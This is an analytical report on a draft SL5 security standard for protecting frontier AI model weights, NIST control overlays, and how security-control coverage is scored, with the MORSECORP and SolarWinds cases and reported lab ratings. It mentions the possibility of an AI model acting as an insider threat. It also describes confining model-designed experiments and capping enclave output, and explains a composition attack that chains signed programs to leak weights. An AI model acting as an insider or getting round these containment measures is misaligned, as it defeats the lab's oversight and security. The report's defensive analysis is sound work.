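Thiergart and colleagues build on the catalog because it is well tested and the usual choice for high-security organisations. They also say that labs already using it could adopt the new requirements more easily, and that an overlay shows how SL5 differs from existing baselines.

The first reason supports using the catalog as a common language more than as a defence against OC5. NIST lists foreign intelligence entities among the threats its controls address, but long use by government agencies doesn't show that those controls stop such entities. As for the third reason, the draft's comparison is still incomplete. It shows how the draft's text differs from the catalog's, but it doesn't mark which controls an existing high-security baseline already includes.

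That comparison is due in a later version. The authors plan to build the complete standard on Impact Level 6 (IL6), the Defense Department's cloud requirements for classified data. An unfinished online tool, the *SL5 Control Catalog*, describes IL6 as a stack of four sets of requirements:

1. FedRAMP High
2. CNSSI 1253
3. the Classified Information Overlay
4. FedRAMP+, the Defense Department's additions to FedRAMP

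Where two sets disagree, the one later in the list takes precedence. For example, if FedRAMP High and CNSSI 1253 set different time limits for the same control, the provider follows CNSSI 1253. SL5 would start from the combined set, change some selections and add controls. The tool also has optional extras for labs that also assume, for example, that an AI model may act as an insider or that the construction firm is untrustworthy.

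A lab that met every requirement in version 0.1 would still be far from meeting the planned SL5 standard. According to version 0.1, SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, which would bring the total number of controls into the hundreds.

### What the 43 controls ask for

Version 0.1 contains 43 controls and enhancements from ten families. All come from SP 800-53 except an inventory of suppliers, which comes from SP 800-161, NIST's guide to supply chain risk.

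| Family | Controls | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Access control (AC) | 4 | Two-person approval; quarantine and screening of outside data |
| Configuration management (CM) | 1 | Only approved software runs next to the weights |
| Identification and authentication (IA) | 1 | AI chips prove their identity before they exchange data |
| Physical and environmental protection (PE) | 3 | Double-door entrances, escorts, shielding against stray signals |
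| Program management (PM) | 1 | A programme against insider threats |
| Personnel security (PS) | 3 | Five tiers of vetting and obligations |
| System and services acquisition (SA) | 5 | Security features in chip contracts; checks on outside developers |
| Supply chain risk management (SR) | 9 | Supplier reviews, inspection of parts, protection against tampering |
| System and communications protection (SC) | 11 | Isolated networks, caps on outgoing data, encryption |
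| System and information integrity (SI) | 5 | Signed code and firmware; analysis of hostile data |

About half of the 43 controls are already in NIST's high baseline, and the draft tightens or explains them. For ten controls, most of them about suppliers, the guidance mainly refers the lab to SP 800-161, while for others it describes a new technical design in some detail.

The draft also leaves many parameters for the lab to set. Of the 43 controls, 36 contain parameters, and the draft formally sets at least one value in 19 of them. It sets none in the other 17, though the guidance often narrows the lab's choice.

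### The network around the weights

Most of the technical requirements make sense only in light of the draft's network design. A lab trains, studies and runs its protected models on the SL5 Network, which has no connection to any outside network but may span several sites joined by encrypted links. The network contains weight enclaves, which are isolated groups of machines with direct access to the weights.

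Any work that needs the weights, such as training or research into a model's inner workings, takes place inside an enclave. Researchers cannot write and run code there interactively, because every program must first be tested and digitally signed. Experiments that a model designs itself run elsewhere on the SL5 Network, in a confined environment with few privileges. This split is meant to keep the strictest rules from slowing down all of the lab's research.

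### Signed code: SI-7(15)

The catalog's version of SI-7(15) requires an organisation to use cryptography to authenticate certain software or firmware before installing it. The usual method is a digital signature. An approved signer computes it from the code with a secret key, and the receiving machine checks it with a matching public key. If anyone has altered the code since, the check fails. The organisation chooses which components to cover, so a company could meet this requirement by checking only the firmware updates for its servers.

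The SL5 draft fills the blank with all code that runs inside weight enclaves on AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models. This includes operator binaries, small compiled programs that each carry out a step such as multiplying two matrices. The draft also requires an accelerator to verify the code's signature before executing it, while the catalog requires verification only before installation. The later check would catch a program that an attacker altered after installation, which the catalog's check could miss.

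A thief may still be able to misuse signed programs, because a signature shows only that someone approved them. Suppose one signed program copies a block of numbers from one part of the chip's memory to another, and a different signed program sends the contents of that second part to the host computer. Each is harmless in normal use, but an attacker who controls the host could run them one after the other and send out the weights a block at a time. The guidance calls this a composition attack and requires the lab to prevent it.

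According to Thiergart and colleagues, current implementations have no mechanism against composition attacks, in which approved operations are combined to leak data, so a lab could sign every program it runs and still be vulnerable. They suggest two possible defenses. The chip's firmware could check that operations run only in an approved order, or the lab could merge many operations into larger programs and verify that these leak nothing, alone or in combination. They say it is an open question whether either approach would work for normal training and research.

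NIST's high baseline already includes SI-7(15), so a lab may have implemented it in the weaker form, signing server firmware but not everything that touches the weights. An inventory that lists only control numbers would not show the difference.

### A cap on outgoing data: SC-7(10)

NIST's discussion of SC-7(10), the enhancement on preventing exfiltration, lists techniques such as watching for unusual traffic, searching for hidden messages and using tools that detect data leaks. Most of these depend on recognising the theft as it happens, and an OC5 attacker would probably be good at disguising it.

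The draft adds a hardware cap at the edge of the enclave on how fast data can leave, so that copying the weights would take too long to be useful to an attacker. Monitoring continues, but the cap limits the loss if monitoring fails.

RAND proposed similar limits with provisional figures. The draft instead has each lab calculate its own figure from the size of its model and the attackers it expects. It also leaves the frequency of exfiltration tests blank, a problem carried over from the catalog's version.

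The cap also depends on an assumption, which the authors state openly: the weights must be much larger than the output the lab needs to let through. Automated research could strain this. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model each write 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token:

10,000 × 50 × 4 = 2,000,000 bytes per second.

Over a 30-day month that comes to about 5.2 terabytes, which is about five times the size of a one-terabyte model and a hundred times the 50 gigabytes a month that RAND suggested for SL5. A cap high enough to allow all of this text would also be high enough to let the weights out.

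The lab would therefore have to keep most of the text inside the enclave. The draft suggests stripping out a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave, or passing on only combined results. Systems that need a lot of data could move into the enclave. The protected model could also send out a short research plan and leave the detailed work to less capable models outside. If these measures were not enough, the lab would need an alternative control, which the draft does not specify.

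### What the catalog could not supply

SP 800-53 has physical controls for doors, visitors and stray electronic signals, but it doesn't explain how to build a room that resists a foreign intelligence service. For that, the adaptation draws on Intelligence Community Directive 705, which governs the rooms where US agencies handle some of their most sensitive intelligence.

Under the draft, all SL5 Network equipment sits in "red zones" built to a suitable subset of these rules. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous, soundproofed barrier. The draft bans wireless devices and allows windows only where a safety code requires them. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is stored in the open and within 15 if it is locked away. Radio shielding keeps signals from leaking out of the room, and machines that process protected models also need shielded racks. These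 racks must reduce signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold cut in power, across a wide range of frequencies.

The draft is stricter than the rules it borrows in one respect. Government facilities need hardened, alarmed conduits only for unencrypted traffic that leaves the secure area, but the draft also requires them for encrypted enclave traffic.

However, oversight is weaker than at an intelligence facility, where a government body accredits the site and the people inside hold government clearances. In the draft, a lab's own chief security officer or site manager accredits the red zone, and the lab's own vetting replaces the clearances. The authors ask whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. That doubt seems fair, since the company certifying the building is also paying for it and wants to start using it.

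The catalog has general language that suits AI accelerators. SC-49 calls for hardware-enforced separation between security domains that the organisation defines, and the draft names the accelerator and its host computer as the two domains. The accelerator must be able to deny the host access to its memory even if an attacker has taken full control of the host. It must also encrypt what it sends to other accelerators and resist physical tampering.

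The draft identified no commercial chip that met all of these requirements in March 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, relied on a protected area of the host's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, and commercial threat models excluded physical attacks. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, doesn't require the owner to trust the main processor, so the idea seems feasible. But chip makers have to include such features before a design goes to manufacture, and development takes years. Until they do, a lab that writes the features into its purchase contracts, as the draft's version of SA-4 requires, may still be unable to buy a chip that has them.

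Other resources are available only to government agencies and their contractors. These include encryption devices that the NSA certifies to a higher standard than the commercial one in the draft, and the Trusted Foundry programme, a scheme for secure chip supply. In place of the NSA-certified devices, the draft requires two commercial ones from different manufacturers, placed one after the other on each link between sites, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

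Vetting is the most important case. The draft sorts every position at a lab into one of five sensitivity levels. All staff complete a disclosure form modelled on the one for federal clearances, and staff at the top two levels are also interviewed, along with their references. The lab rescreens staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only top-level staff may enter a red zone unescorted, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. But a private company has no access to government intelligence files, and according to the draft, even this programme would probably not be enough against OC5.

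### Questions the authors leave open

Thiergart and colleagues identify three main uncertainties. They don't know whether private vetting can be sufficient or whether labs will need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. They also don't know whether anyone can reliably detect data designed to corrupt a model, and they aren't sure that long-distance links can be secured against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in series.

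The second uncertainty weakens five of the 43 controls. The draft treats poisoned training data and similar material as "malicious code" and requires a lab to hold all outside data in a staging area until it passes screening. It also says that the best available detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. A lab could therefore comply with the draft by building the staging area, installing the best filter on the market and funding research into better ones, and an OC5 operation might still get its data through.

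The third rule, which could be expensive, confines each weight enclave to a single facility and bars direct network connections between enclaves at different sites. Any transfer too large for the output cap must go on encrypted physical media. Training one model across several data centres normally involves frequent exchanges of very large updates, so the rule could make such training impossible. The paper offers one speculative alternative, in which the sites train separately and exchange updates on physical media once a day.

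An appendix lists further questions, including how large the output cap should be, how well racks need to be shielded, whether an enclave needs its own building or just its own rack, and how to screen staff who are not US citizens. These are large gaps for a standard, but they were presumably listed early so that labs could still change their building plans. The requirements rest on design arguments and expert judgement because no lab has yet run an enclave of this kind to test them on.

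### NIST's overlays for AI systems

NIST began its own project, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), in 2025. NIST plans a volume on methods followed by four volumes of overlays, covering predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents. It presents the overlays as a voluntary starting point that organisations can adopt in whole or in part.

The overlays assume that an organisation has rated its AI system as moderate impact and has already implemented the moderate baseline. They then add or explain controls where the AI requires it. This starting point is reasonable for many companies but doubtful for a frontier lab, whose model weights would probably make the system high impact. NIST has asked for comments on the assumption and intends to revisit it.

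The January 2026 outline on predictive AI is the only overlay with any detail so far. Its two examples are a company that predicts when equipment will fail and one that screens job applicants. The outline matches attacks from a NIST taxonomy to controls, sets aside those the baseline should already cover, and tailors the rest. Eleven controls have draft text, and NIST proposes 48 more.

The changes are light. All eleven entries revise the catalog's discussion, but none alters the requirement itself. Only one, on vulnerability scanning, suggests a value for a parameter. That value is to scan after significant changes to the model and otherwise at "organization-defined intervals", which still leaves the organisation to choose the interval.

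Only four items appear both among these 59 and among the 43 in the SL5 draft. The two documents have different purposes, so a small overlap is natural. But even where they choose the same control, they can mean different things by it, as with SC-7(10):

| | Catalog | SL5 draft | NIST's predictive AI outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| What might leave | Any information | Above all, the weights of protected models | Information about the model and its training data, drawn out through use |
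| Stage of the model's life | Not specified | Any stage at which machines hold the weights | Deployment and maintenance |
| Main defence | Left to the organisation | A hardware cap on outgoing data | Additional protections, not specified |
| Exfiltration tests | At intervals the organisation chooses | Same as the catalog | Could look for data an attacker has planted; frequency depends on sensitivity and importance |

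NIST suggests that exfiltration may have less impact during development and training, when ordinary IT methods may prevent it. This is plausible for a company that uses AI to screen job applicants, but a frontier lab's weights may be most valuable before release, when no competitor has seen what the model can do.

The volume for AI developers should be more relevant. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, it would link SP 800-53 controls to two existing publications, one on secure development practices for generative AI and one, still a draft, on managing the misuse of powerful models. The first identifies which parts of a model are critical for security and how to protect them. NIST names model weights among the components its overlays will address, but it has not published control text for developers.

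NIST's overlay project is behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay for comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, it moved the date to the third quarter, ending in June 2026. In October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed the January outline as the latest document. The project is now called COSIS because an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

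On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks that focuses on AI agents and appears to be the successor to the one the overlays are based on. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December. It plans to finish the whole series of overlays in 2027 if resources allow, which would leave little time before the SL5 Task Force's target date for labs to be ready.

### Other guidance and government rules

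An overlay is one of several ways to adapt the catalog. The SAFE-AI framework from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, is narrower and picks out only the SP 800-53 controls that the presence of AI affects. This helps an organisation that already uses the catalog to see what it should reconsider. However, the framework may leave out controls that a lab would want against a state but that AI doesn't change, such as guarded doors to server rooms.

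A risk-management profile from the University of California, Berkeley (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) addresses developers of general-purpose models more directly. Security is one part of such a profile, which also covers other harms a model might cause. Such guidance can point a developer towards a baseline, but others have to do the control-by-control work.

All of this guidance is voluntary, but the US government has also tried to set requirements by law. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule, an export regulation, attached security conditions to the storage of advanced model weights. Commerce later dropped the rule. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Defense Department to develop a security framework for AI. The department can write such a framework into its contracts, which would give it more force than an overlay. As with FedRAMP,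 though, it might not cover the machines that hold a lab's other models.

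## How implemented controls are turned into a score

A baseline or an overlay gives a lab a list of required controls. To measure how much of the list the lab has implemented, an assessor decides whether each control is in place, then combines hundreds of these decisions into one score. NIST's assessment guide explains in detail how to make the decisions but not how to combine them into a score. The Defense Department does score its contractors, using SP 800-171, the requirements that NIST condensed from the moderate baseline.

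### From a control to a finding

SP 800-53A is the catalog's companion guide for assessors. According to NIST, they can use it to verify that an organisation has implemented its controls, and that the controls meet their stated objectives and achieve the desired outcomes.

NIST splits each control into determination statements, which are short claims that an assessor can find true or false. The first clause of SC-7, the boundary protection control, becomes four statements:

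- the organisation monitors communications at external interfaces;
- it controls communications at external interfaces;
- it monitors communications at key internal interfaces;
- it controls communications at key internal interfaces.

The clauses on separate subnetworks and managed interfaces add one statement each, so SC-7 has six statements. myctrl.tools' *Boundary Protection Assessment* shows that NIST's assessment guide for SP 800-171 divides the same clause in the same way.

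An assessor can gather evidence in three ways, according to a NIST text reproduced on CSDN. They can *examine* things such as network diagrams and firewall rules, *interview* the people who run the firewall, or *test* a mechanism by exercising it under set conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do, for example by sending traffic that the firewall ought to block. The Art of Service's *Assessment Objectives and Determination Statements* explains that the assessor then marks each determination statement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". The mark alone doesn't show whether the assessor tested the firewall or only read its rules.

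An SP 800-53A assessment ends with these findings. NIST (2021) stresses that assessments are not about checklists or simple pass/fail results, and the separate findings are more useful than a total score. For instance, they can show that a lab monitors its connections to the internet but not those between its office and research networks.

A score needs another rule, one that turns six findings into a single mark for SC-7. CMMC, the Defense Department's programme for checking contractors, has a strict one. Under eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, the current federal regulation, a requirement is unmet if even one of its statements is unsatisfied. In symbols, with *s* equal to 1 for a satisfied statement and 0 for any other,

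x = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ.

A lab that satisfies five of the six SC-7 statements scores 0 on that control, the same as a lab with no firewall. The percentage of controls implemented also depends on how the failed statements are spread across controls. Suppose a lab has 100 controls of six statements each and satisfies 570 of the 600 statements, or 95 per cent. It has implemented 95 per cent of its controls if the 30 failures all fall within five controls, but only 70 per cent if each falls in a different control.

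### From findings to coverage

Control coverage is the share of required controls that a lab has implemented. Let xᵢ be 1 if control *i* is implemented and 0 if it isn't, and let wᵢ be the weight that the assessor gives it. Then

C = Σ wᵢxᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ.

With equal weights, C is a percentage. The high baseline has 370 items, so each is worth about 0.27 percentage points, whether it blocks unapproved network traffic or requires a yearly review of a policy document. Unequal weights can correct for this, but someone has to choose them and explain what they represent. They might reflect the damage a missing control would cause or, in some newer methods, how much the control hinders a particular attacker.

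The score also depends on how the assessor treats items that don't apply to the lab. Suppose 40 of the 370 items don't apply, perhaps because the lab has no wireless network, and the lab has implemented 264 of the other 330. Its coverage is 80 per cent if the assessor leaves the 40 out, 82 per cent if they count as implemented and 71 per cent if they count as missing. Under CMMC, a requirement that doesn't apply counts as met.

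### The Defense Department's score

The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) starts every contractor at 110 points, one for each requirement in SP 800-171, and subtracts points for each requirement the contractor has not met. The size of each deduction depends on how that failure could affect the contractor's network and the controlled unclassified information (CUI) on it.

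| Deduction | Requirements | Effect of a gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | Could lead to significant exploitation of the network or exfiltration of CUI | Block network traffic by default |
| 3 or 5 | 2 | Depends on how much is in place | Multi-factor authentication |
| 3 | 14 | Specific and confined | Screen people before giving them access |
| 1 | 51 | Limited or indirect | Synchronise system clocks |
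| None | 1 | No assessment is possible | Keep a written system security plan |

The score is therefore

S = 110 − Σ wᵢ(1 − xᵢ).

If a contractor with a security plan has met nothing else, the deductions come to 210 + 10 + 42 + 51 = 313, and the score is −203. Since 313 is also the sum of the weights, the score is simply weighted coverage on another scale:

S = 313C − 203.

A contractor can have a negative score even after implementing many of the requirements. One that has implemented half of them, by weight, scores about −46, and one that has implemented about 65 per cent scores zero.

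CMMC Level 2 keeps these values. At Level 3, every requirement is worth one point, and a contractor needs the maximum Level 2 score before the Level 3 assessment can begin. RAND's SL3 benchmark uses measures from these standards but not the Defense Department's score.

Adding up deductions treats each gap as independent, but the department's own explanation of the weights contradicts this. The department says that failing to limit system access to authorised users "renders all the other Access Control requirements ineffective". A contractor with only that gap loses 5 points and scores 105. If the assessor applied the department's reasoning and deducted the value of all 22 access control requirements, the contractor would lose 54 points and score 56.

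### Two labs with the same count

Two hypothetical labs apply SP 800-171 to their model weights as though the weights were CUI. Each has a security plan and has met 100 of the 110 requirements.

Lab A has ten gaps, each worth one point. For example, it doesn't synchronise its clocks, lock idle sessions or stop staff from reusing old passwords.

Lab B loses five points for each of five gaps. It doesn't block network traffic by default, monitor traffic for signs of attack, control removable drives, scan for vulnerabilities or restrict which software can run. It loses three points each for giving staff more access than they need, not screening them before granting access, and using multi-factor authentication only for remote and privileged users. It loses one point each for not controlling the flow of sensitive data and not protecting that data in storage.

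| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 100 of 110 | 100 of 110 |
| Unweighted coverage | 91% | 91% |
| Points deducted | 10 × 1 = 10 | 5 × 5 + 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 36 |
| Weighted coverage | 97% | 88% |
| Score | 100 | 74 |

The weights put the labs in the order most security engineers would probably choose, but they don't fit a frontier lab in every respect. Lab B loses only one point for failing to protect stored data, the same as Lab A loses for its clocks. That may be reasonable for a contractor with sensitive documents spread across an office network, but a lab's most valuable asset is a very large stored file.

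Different gaps can also produce the same score. A third lab that met everything except the rules on default blocking and removable drives would score 100, like Lab A, but a thief would have two obvious ways to take a file out. The department's supplier database records the total, the date and the kind of assessment, but not the value for each requirement, so an official looking up the two labs would see the same score for both.

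### Which machines the score covers

Every score applies to a particular system, whose boundary the organisation defines in its security plan. Machines outside that boundary don't affect the score. A contractor can draw the boundary narrowly for good reasons, since sensitive data is easier to protect when it is kept on a few machines, but a high score then applies only to those machines.

A FedRAMP authorisation of the system that serves a model to agencies doesn't measure the security of the lab that trains the model. The assessor examines the serving system's firewall, administrators and logs, but the firewall of a separate training cluster could allow all traffic without affecting the authorisation. If a cloud company serves the model from its own authorised platform, the assessment covers that company's controls more than the lab's.

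An average across systems can hide the weakest one. If coverage is 100 per cent on the serving system and 40 per cent on the training cluster, the average is 70 per cent, but a thief who wants the weights can target the training cluster.

The authorisation is still some evidence about the lab, because it covers the copy of the weights on the serving system, which may be the copy most exposed to outsiders. Some controls also cover more than one system. An organisation may run boundary protection as a common control for all or part of its network, according to the SC-7 entry on Open Security Architecture, a website that catalogs security controls. Staff screening and company-wide logins are often shared in the same way. A reader who knew which controls the two systems shared could apply some of the findings to the other system, but the authorisation alone doesn't identify the shared controls.

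A lab's score can also include inherited controls, which another company operates. A lab that rents space in a cloud company's data centre doesn't guard the doors itself, so it takes credit for the provider's guards. This is sensible if someone has checked that the provider has the controls. Otherwise, part of the lab's score depends on an assumption about the provider.

### What counts as done

The Defense Department gives partial credit for only two requirements. A contractor loses three points instead of five for encryption that lacks federal validation, and likewise for multi-factor authentication that covers only remote and privileged users. For other requirements, a contractor generally gets full credit or none. A better product doesn't raise the score, because any solution that meets the requirement is acceptable.

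A plan to finish implementing a requirement doesn't count as progress. In the department's example, a contractor has completed 75 per cent of its multi-factor authentication rollout and has a plan for the rest, but the assessor still marks the requirement "not implemented".

Assessors treat later faults more leniently. If a software update invalidates the certification of an encryption product that the contractor had properly installed, and the contractor has a suitable plan to fix it, the assessor scores the requirement as implemented. The repair has no standard deadline and only has to be reasonable.

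Some permanent gaps also count as implemented. The department calls them enduring exceptions and gives specialised manufacturing equipment and unique laboratory environments as examples. The contractor must describe the exception in its security plan, along with anything it has done to reduce the risk. CMMC has kept this rule and the one on temporary faults.

A frontier lab might argue that a cluster of AI chips is such an environment, because ordinary monitoring software won't run on it. An assessor could object that exceptions are meant for isolated cases, and that the lab's most important machines don't qualify. But if the assessor accepted the argument, the lab could score 110 with a known gap on the machines that hold the weights.

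### Who does the marking

The department distinguishes three kinds of assessment by how much confidence the result deserves:

| Assessment | Who does it | What they look at | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | The contractor | Its own security plan | Low |
| Medium | Defense Department staff | The plan's account of how the contractor meets each requirement | Medium |
| High | Defense Department staff | The plan, other documents, and evidence or demonstrations that the requirements are in place | High |

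All three assessment levels calculate the score the same way. Even in a High assessment, the assessors don't need access to the contractor's network, so high confidence means confidence that the controls exist as described, not that anyone has tried to get past them.

A contractor's own score can be far from an outside assessor's. MORSECORP, a contractor for the Army and the Air Force, reported a score of 104 in January 2021, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP left the 104 in the government's system until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena about its security. It admitted these facts when it settled in March 2025.

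A score of 104 implies between two and six unmet requirements. The consultant found that the company had failed to implement 78 per cent of the measures, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2025) reports, which is about 86 of the 110. Converted to weighted coverage, the two scores are

(104 + 203) ÷ 313 = 98 per cent and (−142 + 203) ÷ 313 = 19 per cent.

An unweighted count of the requirements the consultant found to be met gives 22 per cent, so the weights hardly changed the result. Nearly all of the 246-point difference came from different judgements about which requirements the company had met. Some of the company's systems may have changed in the 18 months between the two scores, but it's hard to see how about 80 requirements could have lapsed.

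MORSECORP's other admissions are examples of the problems of boundary and inheritance. For more than four years it used an outside company to host its email without making sure the host met the equivalent of FedRAMP's moderate baseline. Until January 2021, when it reported its score of 104, it also lacked a consolidated security plan for each of its systems. Under the department's rules, an assessor can't produce a score without such a plan.

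Foley & Lardner points out that the settlement doesn't indicate that anyone broke in. The government alleged that the company had claimed payment while knowingly failing to meet the terms of its contracts. A whistleblower brought the case and received $851,000 of the settlement. According to Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025), it was the first settlement of its kind based on a contractor's failure to promptly correct its own score after a worse outside assessment.

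In February 2025, the health insurer Health Net and its parent Centene also agreed to pay about $11.25 million over allegations, which they denied, that they had failed to fully implement controls from SP 800-53 itself, according to Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP Over Cybersecurity Program*.

### SolarWinds and its 6 per cent

The second case, SolarWinds, is less clear-cut. The company makes software that other organisations use to manage their networks. In 2020 it discovered that attackers, later identified as Russian, had hidden a backdoor called SUNBURST in its Orion product. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security.

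Part of the evidence was an internal assessment against SP 800-53. According to the SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024), a SolarWinds compliance manager went through 325 controls in June 2019 to see what it would take to get certain products through FedRAMP. The manager sorted them as follows:

| Finding | Controls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Programme or practice in place | 21 | 6% |
| May be in place but needs detailed review | 106 | 33% |
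| No programme or practice in place | 198 | 61% |

The SEC's figure of 6 per cent is a minimum. If every control in the middle row had turned out to be in place, coverage would have been 127 ÷ 325, or 39 per cent. Even that would be poor. The SEC also said that an assessment in April 2021 found nearly the same share of controls completely unmet as this one.

The two sides disagreed about what the assessment covered. SolarWinds' *Setting the Record Straight on the SEC and SUNBURST* called it a preliminary self-assessment of a small subset of products, none of them affected by the attack. The SEC replied that many of the 325 controls concerned the whole organisation. One covered monitoring the organisation's systems for unusual use of accounts, and the manager had found that the organisation didn't do this. Both points can be true, because a product assessment may reveal a good deal about a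 company's shared controls but nothing about the security of its other products.

SolarWinds got a much better result for the same year when it scored itself from 0 to 5 on the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, the general guide to managing cyber risk. According to SolarWinds' *Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint* (2024), its average rose from 2.5 in 2018 to 3.0 in 2019. These scores measure maturity, meaning how consistent and well documented a practice is, and a 3 stands for a documented, detailed approach. The company could therefore score 3 out of 5 on one scale and 6 per cent on another in the same year without either figure being false.

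Customers saw neither number before the attack. SolarWinds said on its website that it followed the Cybersecurity Framework, and argued in court that this was accurate because the framework is for self-assessment and has no minimum score. The SEC thought it misleading to advertise the framework without disclosing the results.

No court decided the question. In July 2024 the judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue. In April 2025 SolarWinds asked for judgment without a trial, saying the SEC now admitted that the company had routinely implemented the policies in dispute, according to MLex's *SolarWinds moves for judgment against US SEC claims over cyberattack* (2025). MLex's *US SEC opposes SolarWinds' motion for summary judgment* (2025) reports that the SEC opposed the request and wanted a jury to weigh the company's explanations. In July 2025 the parties told the judge they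 had settled in principle, but no settlement followed, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025).

On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the case. Its *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025) ended the case with prejudice, so the agency can't bring the same claims again, and neither side paid the other's costs. The SEC described the dismissal as an exercise of its discretion that didn't necessarily reflect its position on other cases. The dismissal therefore doesn't show that SolarWinds' security was good or that the 2019 assessment was wrong.

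American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared the lawsuit would discourage security chiefs from writing down weaknesses. If a lab scores itself, an honest low score can become evidence against it. MORSECORP's settlement gives companies some incentive to score honestly, since it penalised a company for leaving a false high score in place, but only where a contract requires a score. A lab with no such contract could avoid both risks by not keeping a score.

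### What scores are good for

These failures come mostly from the scoring's inputs and scope, and the method itself has strengths. The Defense Department's rules set the requirements and their point values and settle many awkward cases in advance, so two assessors who agree on the facts should usually arrive at the same score. RAND's levels are harder to apply as consistently because they leave "likely" undefined.

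A common rule also makes it possible to compare companies with each other and with their own past results. The department introduced its method partly so that its offices could look up one result for a company instead of checking each contract separately. SolarWinds' lack of progress between 2019 and 2021, if the SEC's account is right, was visible only because someone had assessed similar controls twice.

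Security teams probably get the most use from the individual items behind the total. Each deduction corresponds to an unmet requirement that someone can fix, and the department expects a plan for every gap and a date for reaching 110. Lab B could see that closing its five largest gaps would raise its score from 74 to 99. In 2019, SolarWinds' manager used the 325 controls to estimate the work ahead, and a list with 106 uncertain entries is good enough for that.

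A score is also specific enough to disprove. MORSECORP's consultant could contradict the company's score of 104 because the rules determine what a company needs to claim it. A statement that a company "follows" a NIST framework is much harder to contradict, as the SEC found over two years of litigation.

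## What ratings frontier labs have received, and on what evidence

Public ratings of frontier labs are much rougher than a contractor's score out of 110. The best known comes from the Financial Times, which reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Reuters could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately answered requests for comment.

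The newspaper also quoted Brianna Rosen, who once worked at the National Security Council and has looked into how the two labs protect themselves. She rated the companies slightly lower. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article by attacksurfaceai, gives frontier AI companies a single rating as a group. Anthropic described its own security in a risk report published in August 2026, which includes an appendix on the protection of model weights. ai.rud.is summarises the appendix in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

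| Date | Rater | Labs | Yardstick | Access | Result | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported 4 December 2026 | RAND, according to Anthropic | OpenAI, Anthropic | RAND's levels | None to Anthropic's internal systems, according to Anthropic | At or just below SL3 | Unclear |
| December 2026 | Brianna Rosen | OpenAI, Anthropic | RAND's levels | Unspecified | Not fully at SL3 | Apparently both measures and attackers |
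| 14 August 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Its own ASL-3 standard | Full | Criminals and corporate spies in scope; the most capable state attackers out of scope | Attackers the lab aims to stop |
| 2026 | attacksurfaceai | Frontier AI companies as a group | RAND's levels | Unspecified | "Broadly equivalent" to SL3 | Attackers the labs could stop |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic have individual ratings here. The newsletter gives one level for the whole industry, which presumably includes other developers such as Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but readers can learn little about any one company from it.

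### What "at or just below SL3" could mean

The December rating of "just below" SL3 could refer to whether a lab has the measures on RAND's SL3 list or to whether it is likely to stop an SL3 attacker. The word "just" fits the first reading better, because SL3 adds about 40 measures to those of SL2 and a lab could lack only a few of them. On the second reading, a lab just below SL3 would have slightly too small a chance of defeating a criminal syndicate. RAND never put a number on "likely", so it's hard to see how anyone would measure such a small shortfall.

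Whether the labs are at security level 3 (SL3) or just below it matters more than most of the coverage suggests. Faisal explains that a lab at SL3 can keep out cybercrime syndicates and other groups without state backing. Mehta writes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that the companies' safeguards may be effective against such attackers, but this follows only if the labs are at SL3. A lab below SL3 has reached SL2 at most, which RAND defines as likely to thwart most professional opportunistic efforts. A well-funded criminal group that chose the lab as its target might still get through. The summary above Mehta's article puts both labs "below" level 3, while the article itself says "at or below".

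Rosen's wording is firmer. The newspaper quotes Rosen as saying that the two labs are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which is well below what a lab needs against a state as capable as China. The word "fully" suggests that Rosen was comparing the labs with the list of measures, while the rest of the sentence is about attackers. Rosen may have relied partly on the same reviews as the newspaper's two sources, so the quotation may not be a second, independent rating.

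It is also unclear which part of a lab the level applies to. EconoTimes notes that the level concerns the labs, while the warning about hackers concerns their AI systems. RAND defines a security level as a property of a system, and a lab may keep weights on several systems. An average across them would hide the weakest, as it does with coverage scores. A lab might be rated "just below SL3" if its customer-facing servers reach SL3 but its training cluster reaches only SL2, yet its weights would be easier to steal than that rating implies.

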